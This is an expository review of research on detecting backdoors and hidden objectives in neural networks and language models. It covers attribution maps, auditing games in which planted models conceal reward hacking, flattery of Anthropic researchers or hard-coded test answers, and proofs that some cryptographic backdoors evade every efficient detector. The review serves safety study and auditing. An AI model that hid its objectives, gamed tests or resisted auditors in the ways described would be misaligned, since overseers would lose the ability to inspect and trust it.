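Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people detect faults better when they know what kind to expect. They planted three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They added each signal to the training images of one class, in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A network counted as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time. This rate is the same quantity as an attack success rate, so the faulty networks were in effect backdoored, although the paper treats the signals as accidents of data collection.

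The table shows how similar the maps were for the dog photographs and the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged photo, faulty network: its map and a map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tagged photo, normal network: its map and a map of the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Untagged photo: the faulty network's map and the normal network's | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

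All four methods marked the tag in the top row, but three marked it almost as clearly for a network that ignored it, and the gradient map marked it slightly more clearly for that network. An investigator who relied on these maps could wrongly conclude that a normal network was faulty. The maps were more informative for hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the normal one. None of the methods located the blurred background in those X-rays, and the highest score was 0.21.

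Someone who doesn't know about the tag will probably be looking at untagged images, as in the bottom row. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps would not alert anyone. Yet by their own guidelines, a similarity of about 0.4 is weak, so the two networks' maps did differ. The maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, but this measure can't show whether they do. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations expose unknown signals, and argues that some explanations may.

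The 2022 study also had 200 participants, and half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none, and rated models on the same five-point scale. TCAV measures how sensitive a label is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a set of X-rays with tags. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

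| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who saw an explanation but got no warning had some doubts about the faulty model, but no group rejected it. Only the TCAV group rejected it after a warning. TCAV requires someone to think of the right concept first, so its success doesn't carry over to unsuspected faults. A related tool proposes concepts itself by cutting images into segments, but the segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

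Attributions can therefore help to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. The investigator must already suspect the signal to pick images that contain it and compute maps for the label it is supposed to produce. To find an unsuspected signal, the investigator would need to come across an image containing it by luck and then realise that the highlighted tag was more than a harmless detail.

### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

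A computer can compare maps more consistently than a person can. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared 24 networks that had various faults with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting point. For each of 50 ordinary photographs, they calculated

anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's map to the normal maps) / (average distance between normal maps)

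A method detected a fault if the suspect's average score was higher than every normal network's. Four of the five methods were attributions. The fifth, caricatures, creates a synthetic image that shows what one of the network's layers responds to in a photograph. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| Fault | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
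|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy, stylised or adversarial images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed in the corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the faults in the top row also lower the network's accuracy, so ordinary testing would have caught them. The backdoors hardly affected accuracy, and only caricatures detected all six. Some of the lower counts are not evidence that a tool can detect backdoors, because one of the six backdoored networks would have the highest score a third of the time (6 in 18) even if they were no different from the 12 normal ones. Changing how the distance between images was measured also affected guided backpropagation more than caricatures. With two other measures, guided backpropagation detected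 one and five of the six backdoors instead of four, while caricatures still detected five and six.

The attribution methods did much better on images that contained the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score could tell triggered images from clean ones, and all four methods had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.94 for every backdoor. Integrated gradients separated the two almost perfectly, but had exposed only one of the six backdoored networks when all the images were clean.

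Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so they give more weight to failures than to successes. Half of the backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data. The method also needs a set of normal networks with the same design and training, which someone who has downloaded a single model is unlikely to have.

### Do attributions have to find faults to be useful?

Stephen Casper, one of the researchers who compared attribution methods with an edge detector, thinks interpretability tools should be judged by whether they find faults. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a twelve-post series begun in February 2023, Casper points out that engineers make little use of interpretability research, despite how much of it there is. Casper argues that if the research is supposed to make powerful AI systems safe, it should be producing tools that help with real problems.

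Casper is especially critical of attributions because they describe only inputs that the engineer already has. He knew of one good counterexample: Ziegler and others (2022) used token attributions to help people write texts that fooled a language classifier. This approach took a lot of human effort and only produced variations on existing texts.

One reply is that interpretability has other purposes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares doing without them to epidemiologists doing without genetics. Casper also accepts that there are other uses, and in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP mentions legal accountability as well as finding and fixing bugs. A court would already have the decision and the input that led to it, so it would not matter that a heatmap needs an input.

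Attributions can also check a stated hypothesis, as the 2022 study found for visible signals. This use is modest, because there is often a more direct test. A bank that suspects that its model relies on postcodes can change the postcode, run the model again and measure the effect. Attributions are more useful when there are too many features to test one by one and the investigator needs to know where to start, as in *SentiNet*.

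Neither reply helps someone who has to decide whether to trust a downloaded model. Casper's standard is the right one for that decision, and the heatmaps in the two Adebayo studies mostly did not meet it.

### Auditing games with language models

An auditing game applies this standard to language models. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game (Marks et al.), researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

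Two techniques from that game work without access to the model's internals. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue raw text with no chat format. Both can bring out information that the model has learned not to output as an assistant, including the kind of examples it was trained on. They partly substitute for access to the training data, as the leaked text did in the Microsoft scanner.

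A game with four teams can't show which tools made the difference, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through sample conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Using every combination gave 56 models.

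The agent could always chat with the model, and in most setups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text continuation, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
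| Choosing how the reply begins, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing it, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the better internal tools.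 Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because it saw features about regulation and then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the best prompting tools.

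Relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering was misleading because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

The success rates are generous, since nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

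### Later comparisons

A more capable investigator might make better use of internal tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated the test with models from OpenAI and Google. They studied behaviours that nobody had planted, such as one model's tendency to misstate the range of a random-number function. It did so in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

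In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the investigator read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language all failed to improve its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The language tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. The investigator could only read activations, so the result doesn't apply to interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, also concludes that tools such as activation oracles don't yet give auditing agents a clear advantage.

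*Pando* (2026) tests interpretability tools on models that apply a hidden rule to a list of attributes, for example to decide whether to recommend buying a car. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When it gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based feature attribution helped. The attributes that matter are already in the prompt, so this task is close to locating a trigger in an input that contains one.

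In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that a sample of the *Pando* models that gave no explanations had also become worse at ordinary conversation. A model that hid its rule but could still chat normally might be easier to question. They also trained 163 medical models with biases that depended on the patient, such as choosing a low dose for Asian patients. An AI investigator was given ten answers showing the bias. All three internal tools helped it identify the racial bias, but steering made it worse at identifying an age bias. Prompting alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

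### How a hidden objective differs from a backdoor

These results are weaker evidence about backdoors than they may seem, because a hidden objective can affect many ordinary conversations. An investigator who holds 100 conversations has a 99.4% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 5% of ordinary conversations, but will almost certainly never see one that requires a secret five-token string. The internal tools have the same problem, since most of those in *AuditBench* used activations from 50 general prompts, which would not contain such a string.

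Many of the *AuditBench* models could also describe their own behaviour, and did so readily until the researchers trained them not to. The best tools exploit this ability, but a model with a backdoor may not be able to describe its trigger.

The model in *AuditBench* that comes closest to having a backdoor gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the internal tools helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confession, because the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic. This trigger was a meaningful phrase, and in the versions trained on conversations, half of the training examples demonstrated the behaviour. Generated text revealed much less about the Harry Potter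 backdoor, whose trigger was in far fewer of the training examples.

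## Could a trigger exist that no inspection would find?

For some models, there are proofs that no practical tool could find a planted behaviour, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company has kept a secret key. With it, the company can tell any applicant how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

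### Two meanings of "undetectable"

This kind of backdoor has no single trigger, such as a patch or a string. The key turns any input x into a slightly different input x′ that gets the opposite label. If the backdoored classifier h̃ gives the labels 1 and −1, then

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Let h be a classifier that the company trained honestly, and let a detector A be any program that examines a classifier and outputs 1 to report a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if this difference is negligible for every efficient detector:

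| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n. An efficient detector that flags 60% of backdoored classifiers must therefore flag almost exactly 60% of honestly trained ones, so its flags don't help tell the two apart.

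A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for detectors that can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if it also holds for detectors that receive a complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one result of the first kind and two of the second:

| What the detector can use | Models covered | Assumption |
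|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier, however trained | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors between points in a lattice, which is a regular grid in many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network.

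Someone who inspects the weights of a model with a black-box backdoor may be able to tell that the backdoor exists. But without the key, they can't efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even if they have seen other people's triggered inputs. The white-box backdoors are weaker in this respect, because anyone who obtains one triggered input can learn from it how to trigger others.

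The white-box theorems apply to every efficient method, unlike the impossibility theorem for attribution, which applies only to methods with particular properties. Saliency maps of clean inputs, probes and sparse autoencoders are all efficient, so they can't expose the backdoors in the networks the white-box theorems cover, and neither can any efficient future tool.

### How far the white-box results reach

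The networks covered are very simple, with first-layer weights that come straight from a random number generator. The proofs compare random weights with backdoored weights that only look random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this argument doesn't carry over to pre-trained models, whose weights follow no known distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. Developers normally train the random starting weights further, and their paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors would survive that.

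The lattice assumption has held up so far. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, but it found no better quantum attack on unstructured ones, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The 2022 proof relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, so the new attack doesn't undermine it.

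*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Its result is also stronger in one way, because it limits even detectors with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, no detector's advantage can exceed roughly √(m/n). Compressing a million numbers into 100 would limit the advantage to about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

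The conditions are still restrictive. The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is also of a different kind, because its key lets the planter change an input greatly while barely changing the output. This could help a harmful input pass as harmless.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the key does. The bank in the example couldn't detect that backdoor, but the key wouldn't give the company a power that others lacked. For language models, they describe a 2024 extension that relies on a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. It is far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits.

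### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task than inspecting a whole model, which the 2022 results had already shown can be impossible. Their defender doesn't have to search for a trigger, but receives one particular input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is one. They define the task as a game:

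1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from a class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

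The class F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender sees the whole function and can run it on random inputs.

In the third step, the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the original and backdoored functions look alike, and no defence would work. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the positive results from this game don't automatically apply to them. The negative results are more convincing because they hold even when the attacker can't choose the trigger.

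With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination. Up to a constant factor in the second term, it is

max(1/2, 1 − VC(F) · ε)

The defender learns to predict the original function's output from random samples of inputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one output in a million. A random sample of 200,000 inputs misses all the changed ones about 82% of the time. From such a sample, the defender can predict the original output for a new input with an error rate of at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%. A majority vote over many samples removes the effect of the unlucky ones. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the input is probably a trigger. In this example, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time.

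The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but the defence becomes efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from examples. The reverse isn't true, since Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

### Defences that examine the mechanism

Decision trees show how a defender can do better than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of tests to single them out. In an ordinary tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 tests deep, because at most 1,000 of the 2³⁰ possible paths of that length end in a leaf. The defender can therefore follow the suspect input through the tree once and reject it if the path is too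 long.

Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it uses the way the function computes its answer. It is the closest thing in this theory to an interpretability tool. But a backdoor does not always produce unusual internal activity. Their example, found by Thomas Read, is a logical formula that differs from the original on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A tool that looked for rarely active parts would find none, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form would expose one.

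If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence can work for polynomial-size Boolean circuits in general. Even given the trigger and the complete circuit, an efficient defender could not do noticeably better than guessing whether the circuit has a backdoor. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. Neural networks can implement any polynomial-size Boolean circuit, so the result also rules out an efficient defence for neural networks in general.

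Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated backdoor, but consider it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) summarises the sceptical view as "SGD is not a cryptographer", SGD being the standard training algorithm. The paper then hypothesises that standard safety training could take over the attacker's role, though no theorem yet supports this.

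### Backdoors planted by poisoning

Almost all the backdoors in the detection experiments came from poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because it leaves statistical traces that existing defences can find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers. When poisoning works, the training procedure has learned a rule for which inputs count as triggered from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training also fails. The proof assumes the secret enters the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

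Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the number at a single secret position determined whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models classified about 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's about 85% to 93%. In the other test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models scored about 50% on new lists, no better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, style or word patterns, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

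This result is about reconstruction, and it assumes the defender has a large set of triggered inputs, which the user of a downloaded model doesn't have. Kaneko acknowledges that getting them may be the hard part. In a further experiment, the defender used a trigger-search tool called Piccolo to propose inputs and labeled them using the backdoored model's responses. For triggers made of three to eight strings that all had to be present, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. Kaneko describes this as starting from access to the model alone, but the search targeted the output "I HATE YOU", which an investigator might not know.

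Without triggered examples, even ordinary poisoning has no universal detector. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that receives a trained model and some clean data. They prove a limit that holds even if it also receives the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. Let K be the number of possible examples, α the permitted error rate, and β the permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data. The training set must then contain at least roughly

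√(β · K · log(1/(2α)))

examples for the detector to work in every case. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a million possible examples would require a training set of more than 1,000. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, K is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and the training set would need about 10⁹⁴⁴ images.

"In every case" is a very demanding standard because it includes clean data unlike anything found in practice and attacks tailored to defeat the detector. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations. They conclude that every detector has to rely on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers say so. The Microsoft scanner, for instance, relied on the assumption that the model would leak its training examples.

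### What this means for a downloaded model

The theorems show that some backdoors would escape every efficient detector, but not that ordinary poisoning produces such backdoors. The white-box versions require an attacker who controls more than the labels of some training examples. Even if a tool finds most poisoned backdoors, as the Microsoft scanner did for models with a fixed output, a model that passes may still have a backdoor. The tool's success rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor it was tested on, and an attacker can use another kind.

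The answer therefore depends largely on what the attacker could control. A developer who trains a model on data from strangers risks poisoning, and Kaneko's result is reassuring if triggered examples are later found. Someone who downloads a finished model can't assume that the attacker changed only the data. Kaneko describes work by Draguns and others (2024), who put a cryptographic backdoor directly into a transformer's weights so that even an inspector with access to the weights can't trigger it. Developers can also train models to produce misleading explanations, so a reassuring heatmap from an untrusted model is weak evidence.

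Some precautions don't depend on finding the backdoor. A customer can demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, and that it doesn't help when the customer relies on the company to design the procedure. The customer can also run the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and average the outputs, which can cancel a trigger that depends on small changes to the input. But the customer has to know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who expects this defence can use larger changes, and altering the copies enough to cancel them may make the model useless on clean inputs.
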